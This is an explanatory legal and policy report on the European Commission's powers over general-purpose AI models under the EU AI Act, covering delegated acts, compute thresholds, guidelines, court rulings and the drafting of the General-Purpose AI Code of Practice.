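# The European Commission's Power over General-Purpose AI Rules under the EU AI Act

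## What the Commission may decide, and the legal limits on it

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties apply in stages. Most of them concern AI systems that companies and public bodies use for particular purposes, such as sorting job applicants. A separate chapter, Chapter V, covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and which developers can build into many products. Large language models are the main example. Only the European Commission enforces the rules for these models. It can also change some of the rules, publish its interpretation of others, and judge whether codes of practice cover the rules. Critics say this moves political choices from elected lawmakers to the executive. Defenders answer that fixed rules could not keep up with the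 technology.

The Commission is the EU's executive. It proposes laws and applies them. Its members, one from each country, take office after a vote of the European Parliament. Citizens elect the Parliament's 720 members directly. The Council consists of ministers from the 27 national governments. Parliament and Council, known as the co-legislators, adopt EU laws together.

The AI Office supervises general-purpose models from day to day, but it is part of the Commission, not a separate agency. Under the Act's definition, reprinted alongside *Article 56* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, every reference to the Office counts as a reference to the Commission. The AI Board, made up of representatives of the member states, advises the Commission but cannot overrule it.

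*A Robust Governance for the AI Act* (Novelli, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) describes Chapter V's approach as two-tiered. All providers (the companies that put models on the market) must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. They must also keep technical documentation and give information to the businesses that build on their models, though providers of open-source models are exempt from these last two duties. The upper tier covers models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause, for instance to public health, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". Their providers must also test the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The open-source exemption does not apply to them. A model is presumed to belong to this tier if its training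 took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of computing.

### The instruments, and who can stop them

Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), a delegated act amends or supplements the law itself, but only its non-essential parts. Parliament and the Council can each block a delegated act alone, but neither can rewrite it. To block one, Parliament needs a majority of all its members, 361 of 720, so absences in effect help the Commission. The Council needs a qualified majority, which depends on both the number of states and their population.

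An implementing act sets uniform conditions for applying the law without changing it (Article 291 TFEU). Member states check these acts through committees of their representatives, which the Commission chairs (European Commission, 2024). The committees vote on each draft. Under the "examination procedure", which the AI Act uses, a qualified majority against the draft stops it unless the Commission wins on appeal to a higher committee. If there is no qualified majority for or against the draft, the Commission may usually adopt it. The exceptions include drafts on human health and safety, which could plausibly cover a rule about systemic risk. Parliament has no veto. If it objects that a draft exceeds the Commission's powers, the Commission must review the draft but may keep it.

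Guidelines set out how the Commission reads the Act. They are not binding, and nobody votes on them. Because they are not binding, a company usually cannot ask a court to annul them and has to wait until the Commission takes a decision based on them. The Court of Justice of the European Union has the final say on what the Act means. But the Commission also enforces the rules on general-purpose AI, so a provider that ignores its guidelines takes a considerable risk.

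The Commission also takes decisions about individual companies, for example when it places a model in the upper tier. The company can challenge these decisions in court.

The table lists the powers over general-purpose models as they have stood since 27 July 2026, when the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "AI Omnibus", amended the Act. It follows the marked-up text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

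| Article | What the Commission may do | Instrument | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51(3) | Change the compute threshold; add benchmarks and indicators | Delegated act | Parliament or Council can block |
| 52(4) | Change the criteria for designating models (Annex XIII) | Delegated act | Parliament or Council can block |
| 52(4) | Designate one model as posing systemic risk | Decision | Courts; provider may request reassessment after six months |
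| 53(5) | Set methods for measuring training compute and energy use | Delegated act | Parliament or Council can block |
| 53(6) | Change the lists of required documentation (Annexes XI and XII) | Delegated act | Parliament or Council can block |
| 56(6) | Judge whether a code of practice covers the duties | Published assessment | "Utmost account" of the AI Board's opinion; no veto |
| 56(9) | Set common rules if a code is missing or inadequate | Implementing act | Committee of member states |
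| 41 | Write common specifications where suitable standards are missing | Implementing act | Committee of member states |
| 96 | Explain how it reads the Act | Guidelines | Must involve the AI Board; no veto |
| 88–93, 101 | Demand information, test models, require measures up to a recall, impose fines | Requests and decisions | Courts; AI Board consulted before tests |
| 92(6) | Lay down the procedure for testing models | Implementing act | Committee of member states |

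Until July 2026, the Commission could also approve a code of practice by implementing act and give it general validity across the Union.

Parliament can veto only the delegated acts. It has no vote on guidelines or on the assessment of codes, though providers rely on these in practice to learn what compliance looks like. The legal basis for guidelines on the Chapter V duties is also weak. Article 96 lists subjects on which the Commission must issue guidelines, and these duties are not among them. They are covered only by the article's general opening words, which refer to the practical implementation of the whole Act.

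### Article 97 and the veto in practice

Article 97 sets the same conditions for all the delegated powers in the table. The AI Omnibus did not change these conditions for general-purpose models, as the side-by-side old and new wording in *Article 97* on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows.

The Commission holds the powers for five years from 1 August 2024, until the end of July 2029. It must report on the delegation at least nine months before that, by about the start of November 2028. Parliament and Council then have about six months to oppose an extension, with a deadline three months before the period ends. If either opposes it, the delegation lapses. If neither does, the delegation renews automatically for another five years without a vote, and there is no limit on the number of renewals.

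Either institution can also revoke a power at any time. The revocation takes effect the day after its publication in the EU's Official Journal, or on a later date specified in the decision. It does not affect delegated acts already in force. For example, if Parliament revoked the power after the Commission had raised the compute threshold, the higher threshold would stay in force, and restoring the old one would take new legislation because the Commission could no longer change it.

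For a single delegated act, the Commission first consults experts from each member state. Once it has adopted the act, it notifies Parliament and Council at the same time, and they have three months to object. Either can extend this by another three months. The act enters into force if neither objects, or sooner if both declare that they will not. (Novelli and colleagues give the period as two months, which does not match the Act as adopted.)

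Parliament and the Council have hardly used their veto in most fields. *A dearth of legislative vetoes* (Kaeding and Stack, 2016) counts every veto between 2006 and 2016 of delegated acts and of measures under an older procedure with a similar right of objection. Parliament blocked five delegated acts and eight of the older measures, less than 0.8% of the files before it. The Council blocked two delegated acts and twelve older measures, or 0.2%. There have been vetoes since, and at least one concerned a choice of technology. In July 2019 the Council rejected a delegated act on communication standards for connected cars.

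Kaeding and Stack do not conclude that the right to veto is worthless. Vetoing takes a parliament considerable effort, because members have to understand a technical file and build a majority in committee and then in plenary, all before a deadline. The Commission dislikes open conflict with elected members and will often change a draft to avoid it. On this view, the veto works mainly as a threat. This is hard to verify because the bargaining happens in private, and the argument relies on experience in the United States, where Congress had a similar veto for nearly fifty years and rarely used it. A low number of vetoes is equally consistent with a Commission that gives way early and a Parliament that never reads the files. A change to the threshold for the most powerful AI models would probably attract more attention than the average delegated act, so the general record may understate the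 chance of a veto in that case.

### What lawmakers may not delegate

The veto is a political check on the Commission, but there is also a legal one. Under Article 290, the co-legislators must settle the essential elements of a law themselves and cannot delegate them to the Commission. The Court of Justice has distinguished essential from non-essential elements in a series of cases, the oldest of which predates the European Union.

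*Meroni* (Case 9/56, decided in 1958) concerned a levy scheme for scrap metal. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, had delegated the running of the scheme to two bodies under Belgian private law. An Italian steelmaker contested its bill, and the Court annulled the High Authority's decision. The Court accepted that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers, provided that a court can review their use against objective criteria. Wide discretion may not be delegated, because the delegate's choices would then replace the institution's own, and responsibility for policy would move to a body that was not meant to have it.

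The Court applied this more generously in *Short Selling* (C-270/12, decided in 2014). EU law had given the European Securities and Markets Authority, an EU agency, the power to ban short selling (bets that a price will fall) in an emergency. The United Kingdom asked the Court to strike down the power as too discretionary, but the Court refused. The agency could act only against a cross-border threat to financial markets or stability that national authorities had not adequately dealt with. It had to consult other bodies first, and its measures were temporary. After this ruling, a delegate may make difficult judgments, even ones with large economic effects, as long as the law limits them tightly enough for a court to check them.

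Both cases concerned bodies outside the main institutions, so they bear on the Commission's powers only by analogy. The border surveillance case is more directly relevant. The Council had a power to supplement the Schengen Borders Code, the EU's law on border checks, and used it to set rules for sea patrols. Under these rules, border guards could stop and seize ships, detain the people on board and take them to another country. Parliament had not vetoed the decision, and the Council argued that Parliament had therefore lost the right to sue. In *Case C-355/10* (2012), the Court of Justice rejected that argument and annulled the decision, but left the rules in force until new ones replaced them.

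The Court reasoned that provisions are essential if adopting them requires political choices, that is, weighing conflicting interests against each other. Powers that allow serious interference with fundamental rights can be essential in this sense, whether or not anyone has yet used them to interfere. Three weeks after the judgment, the Council's lawyers sent national ambassadors a note on what now counted as essential (Council of the European Union, *Judgment of the Court of Justice of 5 September 2012* (2012)).

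The test is hard to apply in advance because what counts as essential varies by policy field, and almost any regulatory decision weighs some interests against others. Raising the compute threshold because hardware has become cheaper looks like a technical update, and Article 51(3) ties such changes to technological developments. Common rules under Article 56(9) on how providers must reduce risks to "society as a whole" would be more open to challenge, especially if they limited what people could ask a model or learn from it.

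### The case for flexibility and the case against

The argument for giving the Commission this room is that it can change the rules faster than ordinary legislation can. According to *Recital 173* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, part of the Act's preamble, the delegated powers are meant to keep the framework adaptable "where necessary". The Act itself took more than three years to enter into force after the Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the original draft had no chapter on general-purpose models. Novelli and colleagues call the power to adjust thresholds essential, because developers keep finding ways to build capable models with less computation, which quickly makes a fixed number of FLOP outdated. But ordinary legislation can also move fast when a deadline is approaching, as the AI Omnibus did when it entered into force about eight months after being proposed in November 2025.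 A delegated act needs up to six months after its adoption, on top of the time for drafting and consultation. The Commission's route is still quicker in most circumstances, though by less than the original Act's three years would suggest.

However, these powers also raise worries about predictability and democratic control. A company plans a large training run long before the model reaches the market, so if the threshold or the designation criteria can change within months, it may not know which duties will apply. This is a real problem, but so is a fixed threshold that catches the wrong models, and Parliament and the Council could change that threshold too. The worry about democratic control is more fundamental. Someone has to decide how much risk to public health or fundamental rights is acceptable, and for what benefit, and elected politicians disagree on these questions. Parliament can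 at least veto delegated acts, though it rarely does. The worry is stronger for guidelines and assessments of codes, because the Commission can use them to settle much of what a vague duty means in practice, and Parliament has no vote on them.

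## Compute thresholds and the meaning of systemic risk

A general-purpose model belongs to the upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Nobody can measure capabilities precisely before a model exists, so the presumption in Article 51(2) uses training compute as a proxy. The European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated the cost of reaching the 10^25 FLOP threshold at tens of millions of euros.

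Developers usually estimate training compute by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) and by the number of training tokens (the fragments of text it learns from). Each parameter needs roughly six operations per token, two to make a prediction and four to correct it. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, this gives

6 × (100 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) = 6 × 10^24 FLOP,

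which is below the line. With 20 trillion tokens the same model takes 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and is above it. The crossing point is about 16.7 trillion tokens. If the Commission moved the line to 10^26, the 20-trillion-token version would drop into the lower tier too, and a model of this size would need about 167 trillion tokens to leave it.

The formula covers only the main training run, but the Act counts cumulative compute. Carey (2025) points out in *Regulating Uncertainty* that this includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. A model that starts just below the threshold can therefore cross it later.

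### Getting out of the upper tier, and being put into it

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies book computing capacity well in advance, so under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) they should estimate training compute before the main training run starts.

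When notifying the Commission, the provider can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The most direct way is to show, with actual or forecast benchmark results, that the model is not among the most advanced. The burden of proof is on the provider, and the Commission will assess whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption of systemic risk into question. It will not accept that safeguards have taken a powerful model out of the upper tier, because it considers that such a model still poses risks the provider must keep assessing and reducing. The provider sees a draft of any rejection and can respond, but the upper-tier duties apply in the meantime.

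The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the threshold. The criteria in Annex XIII include the number of parameters, the quality and size of the training data, the types of input and output, the model's autonomy, and its reach, one marker of which is 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Carey notes that the annex does not weight the criteria and leaves unclear whether the Commission must consider all of them. The Commission can update the list by delegated act under the second paragraph of Article 52(4), which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52* reproduces.

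These procedures allow the Commission to change which models count as posing systemic risk without changing the compute threshold. It treats "high-impact" as a level of capability that rises as the best models improve. A new model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would probably have been among the most advanced in 2024. In late 2026 it may well not be, and its provider could ask the Commission on that basis not to classify it as a systemic-risk model. Parliament and the Council cannot veto such decisions, but the provider can challenge them in court.

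### The duty to update the threshold

Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall" adopt delegated acts to amend the thresholds "when necessary" for them to reflect the state of the art. The 2024 questions and answers use the weaker "may". If the duty in the law were strict enough, setting the thresholds would be a technical exercise, and the objection that the Commission is making a political choice would be much weaker.

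EU courts can enforce such a duty. In 2015 Sweden won a case against the Commission in the General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice. The court found that the Commission had broken the law by failing to adopt delegated acts on hormone-disrupting chemicals. But Article 51(3), unlike the chemicals law, sets no deadline, so the Commission can largely judge for itself when a change has become necessary.

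"State of the art" is also imprecise. Article 51(3) gives two examples of relevant developments, better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. More efficient hardware makes large training runs cheaper, so more companies cross 10^25, which is a reason to raise the threshold if the upper tier is meant only for the most advanced models. The definition of high-impact capabilities favours reserving the tier for those models, and the Commission has described its aim the same way, but neither settles whether that means five models or fifty. A model that could help someone make a pathogen in 2024 also does not become safer when newer models are better at it. Whether the extra duties should depend on a model's danger or its rank among other models is a policy question. The word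 "shall" would make it hard for the Commission to defend a threshold without evidence, but it does not determine what the threshold should be.

The Commission has not changed the threshold so far. The European Commission's *Article 51*, a page with the Act's text as of 27 July 2026, still gives it as 10^25, and the Commission does not appear to have published a draft act to change it since. Carey had expected frequent changes because training compute was growing so fast. By Carey's count, about twenty-five models exceeded the threshold in 2025, all of them from private companies. The total in December 2026 must be higher, but an exact figure is hard to give because many developers do not disclose their training compute. As training runs grow, a fixed threshold brings more companies into the upper tier each year, and Parliament and the Council cannot block this because there is no act for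 them to object to.

### Compute as a proxy for risk

Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) argue in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* that compute may quickly become a poor guide to risk, in which case even a well-chosen threshold would not help much. They wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank, with support or input from Amazon and Microsoft, among others. Both companies have an interest in its conclusions, though the paper states that they bear no responsibility for them.

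The paper also gives the case for compute. Models trained with more compute have tended to perform better, and more capable models can do more damage if someone misuses them. People are also likely to use them more widely and rely on them more. A company can calculate compute early, and outsiders can check the figure.

Meyers and colleagues object that companies and officials will focus on the number instead of the risk, and that some companies will try to game it. They also argue that the threshold will include some models that don't pose systemic risk and miss some that do. Their main example is distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one at a fraction of the cost. The small model may inherit many of the large one's risks while staying under 10^25 FLOP. The Commission's guidelines partly address this by counting a distilled version as the same model if the original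 provider made it, but not if another company did. Carey adds that a small model could pose systemic risk if someone built it into critical infrastructure, and that developers can improve performance by using more compute when a model answers questions, which the threshold does not count.

CERRE's list includes reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve a model's reasoning. Reinforcement learning is a form of training, so its compute does count towards the total measured against the threshold.

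Meyers and colleagues suggest the number of users as an alternative to compute, since it is easier to measure, harder to game and independent of the technology. However, user numbers exist only after release, and much of the point of testing a powerful model is to find dangers before then. One user is also enough to cause some harms, such as an attack on a power grid. User numbers seem more useful as an addition to compute than as a replacement for it, and Annex XIII treats them roughly this way.

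Meyers and colleagues also expect the threshold to matter less as the AI Office gains experience and can judge models on fuller evidence. This would probably sort models better, but it would also replace a number that lawmakers wrote, and that any company can check, with the Commission's case-by-case judgment. Critics who want a better measure of risk and less discretion for the Commission will find it difficult to get both.

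### Numbers without a veto

Either Parliament or the Council can block a change to the 10^25 threshold, but neither could block the numbers the Commission published in its July 2025 guidelines.

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Under its guidelines, the Commission will normally treat a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10^23 FLOP and the model can generate text or speech, or create images or video from text. But a model that can only transcribe speech doesn't meet the definition even if its training took 10^24 FLOP, and an unusually versatile model meets it even if its training took less than 10^23 FLOP.

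The figure was ten times lower in the Commission's April 2025 consultation draft, as the law firm Pinsent Masons' *EU moves to clarify AI Act scope for gen-AI* reported. The Commission explained in a footnote that the draft had relied partly on small research models trained by universities and non-profit groups, which it now considered unrepresentative. The Act's preamble refers to models with at least a billion parameters, trained on "a large amount of data". By the formula above, a billion-parameter model reaches the draft figure with about 1.7 trillion tokens and the final figure with about 17 trillion. The Commission in effect decided how much data counts as a large amount, and most models between the draft and final figures fell outside Chapter V as a result. It made this decision after a one-month public consultation and a presentation to the AI Board, and published it about two weeks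 before the duties began to apply.

The guidelines also cover companies that modify someone else's model, for instance by training it further on medical texts. Such a company normally becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used for the original. For the model above, which took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, a third is 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 6.7 trillion additional tokens. The draft set the threshold for the basic duties at a third of 10^22 FLOP, which for this model is under 6 billion tokens, so the final threshold is about 1,200 times higher in this case. If a company cannot find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for upper-tier models and a third of 10^23 FLOP for others.

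The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach these levels. If one does, and the original model is in the upper tier, the guidelines presume that the modified model has high-impact capabilities too. Article 51(2) contains only one presumption, based on the 10^25 figure, so the guidelines in effect add another.

This looks a lot like rule-making, because the numbers apply to everyone and help determine who has legal duties, yet no elected body voted on them. The European Commission replies that guidelines are not binding and that each case still needs its own assessment. Nils Rauer, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, welcomed the draft on similar grounds, arguing that companies need initial direction before there are any judgments and that a company that disagrees can seek a ruling. Under settled case law, such guidelines mainly restrict the Commission, which cannot depart from them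 in an individual case without good reason.

This reply is more convincing for companies than for the public, because the courts are more likely to correct an overly strict reading of the Act than an overly loose one. The Commission relaxed both numbers between the draft and the final text, and a company that escapes the duties has no reason to sue. Citizens or campaign groups who think 10^23 is too high would struggle to challenge it, because EU courts generally require them to show that a measure concerns them directly and individually. The Commission has said it will revise the guidelines as technology changes, but it does not appear to have replaced them, and its page on Article 51 still refers readers to them.

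### The fee rulings for Meta and TikTok

On 10 September 2025 the General Court ruled on a comparable shortcut under another law. The Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms, makes the largest platforms pay an annual fee for their own supervision. The fee must be proportionate to each platform's average monthly users, and the Commission must set out the detailed method in a delegated act. The delegated act it adopted only listed three possible sources of information for counting users. The Commission put the actual method, which relied on two outside data firms, in an annex to the individual decisions that set each platform's fee.

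In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the General Court of the European Union annulled the decision setting TikTok's fee for 2023 for this reason. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *The General Court annuls the Commission's decisions setting the supervisory fee* (2025), confirms the same result for Meta's Facebook and Instagram.

The judges objected to the instrument the Commission had used, not to having a common method for all platforms. They held that the method for counting users was an "essential and indispensable" part of setting the fee, so it belonged in a delegated act, which Parliament or the Council could have blocked. The Commission argued that the annex only explained its reasoning, but the judges concluded from its wording, content and length that it was meant to apply generally to all providers. The Commission also argued that a detailed delegated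 act would be counterproductive because it might need updating every year. The judges rejected this too, partly because the DSA's preamble gives market and technical change as a reason for using delegated acts. They kept the fee decisions in effect for up to twelve months after the rulings become final, so that the Commission could correct the method without first repaying the fees.

The Commission appealed. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment* dates the appeal in Meta's case to 20 November 2025, and MLex's *Meta and TikTok supervisory fee wins appealed by EU Commission* (2026) reported that official notices showed appeals in both the Meta and TikTok cases. The rulings will be a secure precedent only if the Court of Justice upholds them.

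Even then, they would not directly affect the 10^23 figure. The DSA required the Commission to set the fee method by delegated act, but the AI Act has no procedure for defining general-purpose models that way, so the Commission did not bypass one. The fee decisions also required companies to pay, whereas guidelines impose no obligations by themselves.

The annex to the guidelines, which sets out how to estimate training compute, is a closer parallel. The current text of Article 53(5), reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, empowers the Commission to adopt delegated acts setting measurement and calculation methods for providers' documentation. The Commission chose a non-binding annex instead. This was probably lawful, because "empowered" is weaker than the DSA's "shall". But if the Commission penalised a provider by applying the annex as if it were law, the provider could use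 the General Court's reasoning against it. That reasoning would apply even more strongly if the Commission tried to change the 10^25 threshold through guidelines, because Article 51(3) requires a delegated act for that.

### Who decides which risks matter

A company whose model exceeds the compute threshold must assess and reduce systemic risks, but the Act leaves largely open which risks count and how far the company must reduce them. Palumbo (2025) argues in *Delegated Powers, Political Choices* that these are political decisions, which lawmakers may not delegate to companies or the Commission.

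Palumbo, a legal scholar at KU Leuven, starts from the interests the Act protects, such as public security and "society as a whole". The Act does not define them, and people disagree about what they require. Protecting them can also mean restricting someone's rights. The case law on essential elements reserves such choices for the legislature. Yet companies decide first how to handle the risks, and the Commission, as their only supervisor, can steer those decisions. Courts can do little to check the result without an objective standard to apply.

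Disinformation on online platforms shows the difficulty. A platform can delete it, make it less visible, label it or leave it alone, and the choice depends on how one weighs free speech against the harm. One objection is that lawmakers themselves imposed the duty and required platforms to respond proportionately. Palumbo answers that what seems proportionate depends on how serious one thinks the risk is, which is the point in dispute.

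He acknowledges that the Court of Justice has never ruled on political discretion in this kind of risk regulation, so he has to apply principles from quite different cases. He also accepts that the problem is clearer for platforms, which control what their users can post and see. AI models do not host public debate, but many people now use them like search engines, so a safeguard that makes a model withhold information could affect what people can find out. He would keep the duty to manage systemic risks, but he wants lawmakers to settle more of the contested questions themselves.

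The argument is much stronger for some risks than for others. Hardly anyone thinks a model should help make a nerve agent, so the remaining questions, such as how much testing is enough, are mostly for experts. It would be different if the Commission pressed a company to make its model avoid lawful political content to protect democratic debate. Writing general rules also differs from deciding whether one company has met its duties. The Commission has long enforced competition law, which is full of vague terms. Palumbo considers competition law different because its harms are easier to quantify, but that is a difference of degree.

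Carey doubts that the Act decides much, arguing that lawmakers did not know what harm general-purpose models might do and turned their uncertainty into a legal category. High-impact capabilities are whatever the best models currently have, and the 10^25 figure does not indicate which harms the law is meant to prevent. Carey draws a warning from EU fisheries law, where rules on the mesh size of nets rested on the belief that letting small fish escape would protect stocks. Scientists later questioned this because catching the large fish left a genetically poorer stock. Rules on AI models could similarly lock an early scientific guess into law.

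The usual reply is that open wording is lawful and often sensible in a fast-moving field. The Court of Justice has accepted it in media and platform law, both so that rules can keep up with changing circumstances and so that companies can choose how to reach a broad goal. A more exact list of AI risks written in 2023 might already have needed amending. Carey also understates the value of the threshold, which gives companies some certainty because they can calculate their compute before training and know whether they must notify the Commission. But they cannot know from the Act alone what the Commission will accept as adequate risk reduction. Carey, who does not oppose regulating these models, is most concerned that this standard comes largely from a code of practice that the companies helped to write.

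## The Code of Practice and technical standards

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025, spells out the duties on systemic risk that Article 55 of the Act covers in only a few lines. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk.

Under Article 56, the AI Office is to "encourage and facilitate" codes of practice. The Office may invite providers and national authorities to take part, and civil society groups and academics may support the process. The article has little else on procedure and does not specify who writes the text, how to settle disagreements or who must consent to the final version.

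The AI Office itself called for participants in July 2024 and held a first plenary with nearly 1,000 of them that September. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Office also selected the independent experts who chaired four working groups. Thirteen experts led the drafting and took comments on three drafts, the last dated 11 March 2025. By the Commission's final count, more than 1,400 participants sent over 1,600 written submissions. The finished Code came out on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the deadline in Article 56 and about three weeks before the duties began to apply.

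On 1 August 2025 the Commission published an opinion that the Code met the Act's requirements, as CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* reported. The AI Board reached the same conclusion in a separate assessment. The old Article 56(6), reproduced in MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*, also let the Commission approve the Code by implementing act, but it appears never to have done so. A member of Parliament was still asking for such an act when the European Ombudsman took up the matter in February 2026, and the power ended that July.

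### Who signed

About 26 companies initially signed the code, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, and the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not on the list either.

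The Code is legally voluntary, but signing has practical advantages. The Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the Code, and it promised to treat those that had not fully implemented it in the first year as acting in good faith. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to fine both signatories and non-signatories. A company that does not sign must persuade the AI Office, which convened the drafting of the Code, that its own methods are adequate. Wilson Sonsini's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) warned that such companies may face closer scrutiny.

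### Ebers's objections and the final text

The legal scholar Martin Ebers criticised the third draft of the Code in *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (Verfassungsblog, 2025). He compared the Code with harmonised standards, the technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The Court of Justice treats these standards as part of EU law, and a separate regulation governs how the bodies draft them. Ebers expected the Code to have a similar legal effect once the Commission approved it, so he thought its drafting should meet similar requirements. He objected that academics, many with no background in law or standard-setting, were drafting it quickly with a thousand participants and no fixed rules, and without input from Parliament or oversight by member states.

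That last complaint goes too far. The AI Office briefed the AI Board in December 2024, one of the Board's subgroups was due to meet the chairs in January, and Parliament invited the chairs and the Office to a separate meeting. But these were briefings and discussions, and neither Parliament nor the Council could amend the text or stop it. Ebers is right about the missing procedure, and the 2026 amendments did not add one.

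He also argued that the draft contained duties that are not in the Act, and that an implementing act could not lawfully add them. His first example was a commitment by providers of upper-tier models to obtain independent outside assessments of systemic risk before release. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), but it does not require them to use outside evaluators. The Act's preamble mentions independent external testing as one option. The final Code keeps a narrower commitment. Outside evaluators test the model itself, and a provider can go without them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the provider searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

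Another example concerned robots.txt, a file that specifies what automated crawlers may collect from a website. Under the draft, companies would have made reasonable efforts to check whether protected material collected by others came from crawlers that obeyed these files. The final Code dropped this check, but signatories must still obey robots.txt when they crawl the web themselves.

The measure in Ebers's third example stayed in the final Code, with changes. The draft asked providers to take reasonable steps against AI systems that repeatedly produce copyright-infringing content, and to prohibit such uses in their terms. The final version calls for "appropriate and proportionate" technical safeguards and no longer mentions repetition, so it is arguably stricter. Ebers found no basis for such a measure in the Act or in the EU's copyright directive, which he reads as not making model providers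 liable for what others do with their models. The Act does require providers to have a policy to comply with EU copyright law, and that wording is broad enough to support arguments for or against the measure.

The Commission maintains that the Code "does not impose obligations" beyond the Act. This is correct for companies that do not sign. Signatories are more exposed because the Commission will check whether they keep their commitments, but it can fine them only for breaching the Act. If a signatory skipped the outside evaluation, the Commission would have to show that the company's testing without it fell short of Article 55. Ebers's objection would probably reach a court in such a case.

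Vague wording in the Code gives the Commission more freedom than any single extra duty does. *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, an analysis of the second draft, identified ambiguities that leave the AI Office considerable discretion over what to enforce and how. The AI Office also chairs the taskforce in which signatories discuss how to apply the Code.

### Complaints that the Code was too weak

In March 2025 eight of the Act's negotiators wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues' *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) objected that the third draft of the Code made it voluntary to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy. The signatories included five sitting members of Parliament from four political groups, and Carme Artigas, who had negotiated for the Council when Spain held its presidency. They called it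 "dangerous, undemocratic" to narrow an agreed law through a code. Citing the border surveillance judgment on essential elements, they asked Virkkunen to reject the Code if necessary.

The negotiators' legal argument was that the drafters had confused which models belong in the upper tier with which risks their providers must assess. Capability mainly decides the first question, but providers of upper-tier models must assess all systemic risks, and the Act's definition of systemic risk names fundamental rights among the interests at stake. That is a fair reading, but the same definition covers only risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of models. This gave the drafters some basis for leaving out harms such as discrimination, which much weaker models can also cause. The negotiators were writing in a personal capacity, and a court would give more weight to the text than to their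 recollection of what they meant by it.

Civil society groups made a similar complaint in CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), which also covered child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. The final Code partly addressed these concerns. Every signatory with an upper-tier model must assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also consider whether the model poses other systemic risks, including to fundamental rights, but the company makes the initial judgment.

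Brando Benifei, who had signed the letter, and Michael McNamara, his co-chair on Parliament's AI Act working group, welcomed the result. CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation* reported that they acknowledged the lobbying around the drafting but thought the Code had struck a balance. Parliament and the Council later addressed abuse material and intimate images themselves through the AI Omnibus, which bans AI systems that are intended to generate such content, or that foreseeably can and lack adequate safeguards. The ban covers systems, not the underlying models, but it shows that lawmakers can decide a disputed question rather than leave it to a code when they care enough about it.

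The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl blamed the weaker passages on industry. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions* reports their conclusion that large technology companies had "structural advantages" from early on. The Commission openly gave model providers separate workshops with the chairs, on the grounds that the Code was mainly addressed to them. It is harder to show that this access changed the text. The treatment of fundamental rights, for example, could reflect lobbying or the narrow reading of "systemic risk". Groups representing authors, publishers and record companies also thought the copyright chapter gave them too little.

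By contrast, Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced in July 2025 that the company would not sign the Code because it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. He did not say which measures he meant. The output safeguards probably support his claim best, and the commitment to outside evaluation lends it some support. The complaint from Benifei and colleagues does not contradict his, since a code can exceed the law's requirements on testing but fall short of them on which risks to test for.

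Some of these disputes went to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions but cannot annul their decisions. In June 2025 campaign groups prepared a complaint that consultancies hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). The Ombudsman does not appear to have published a finding on the complaint.

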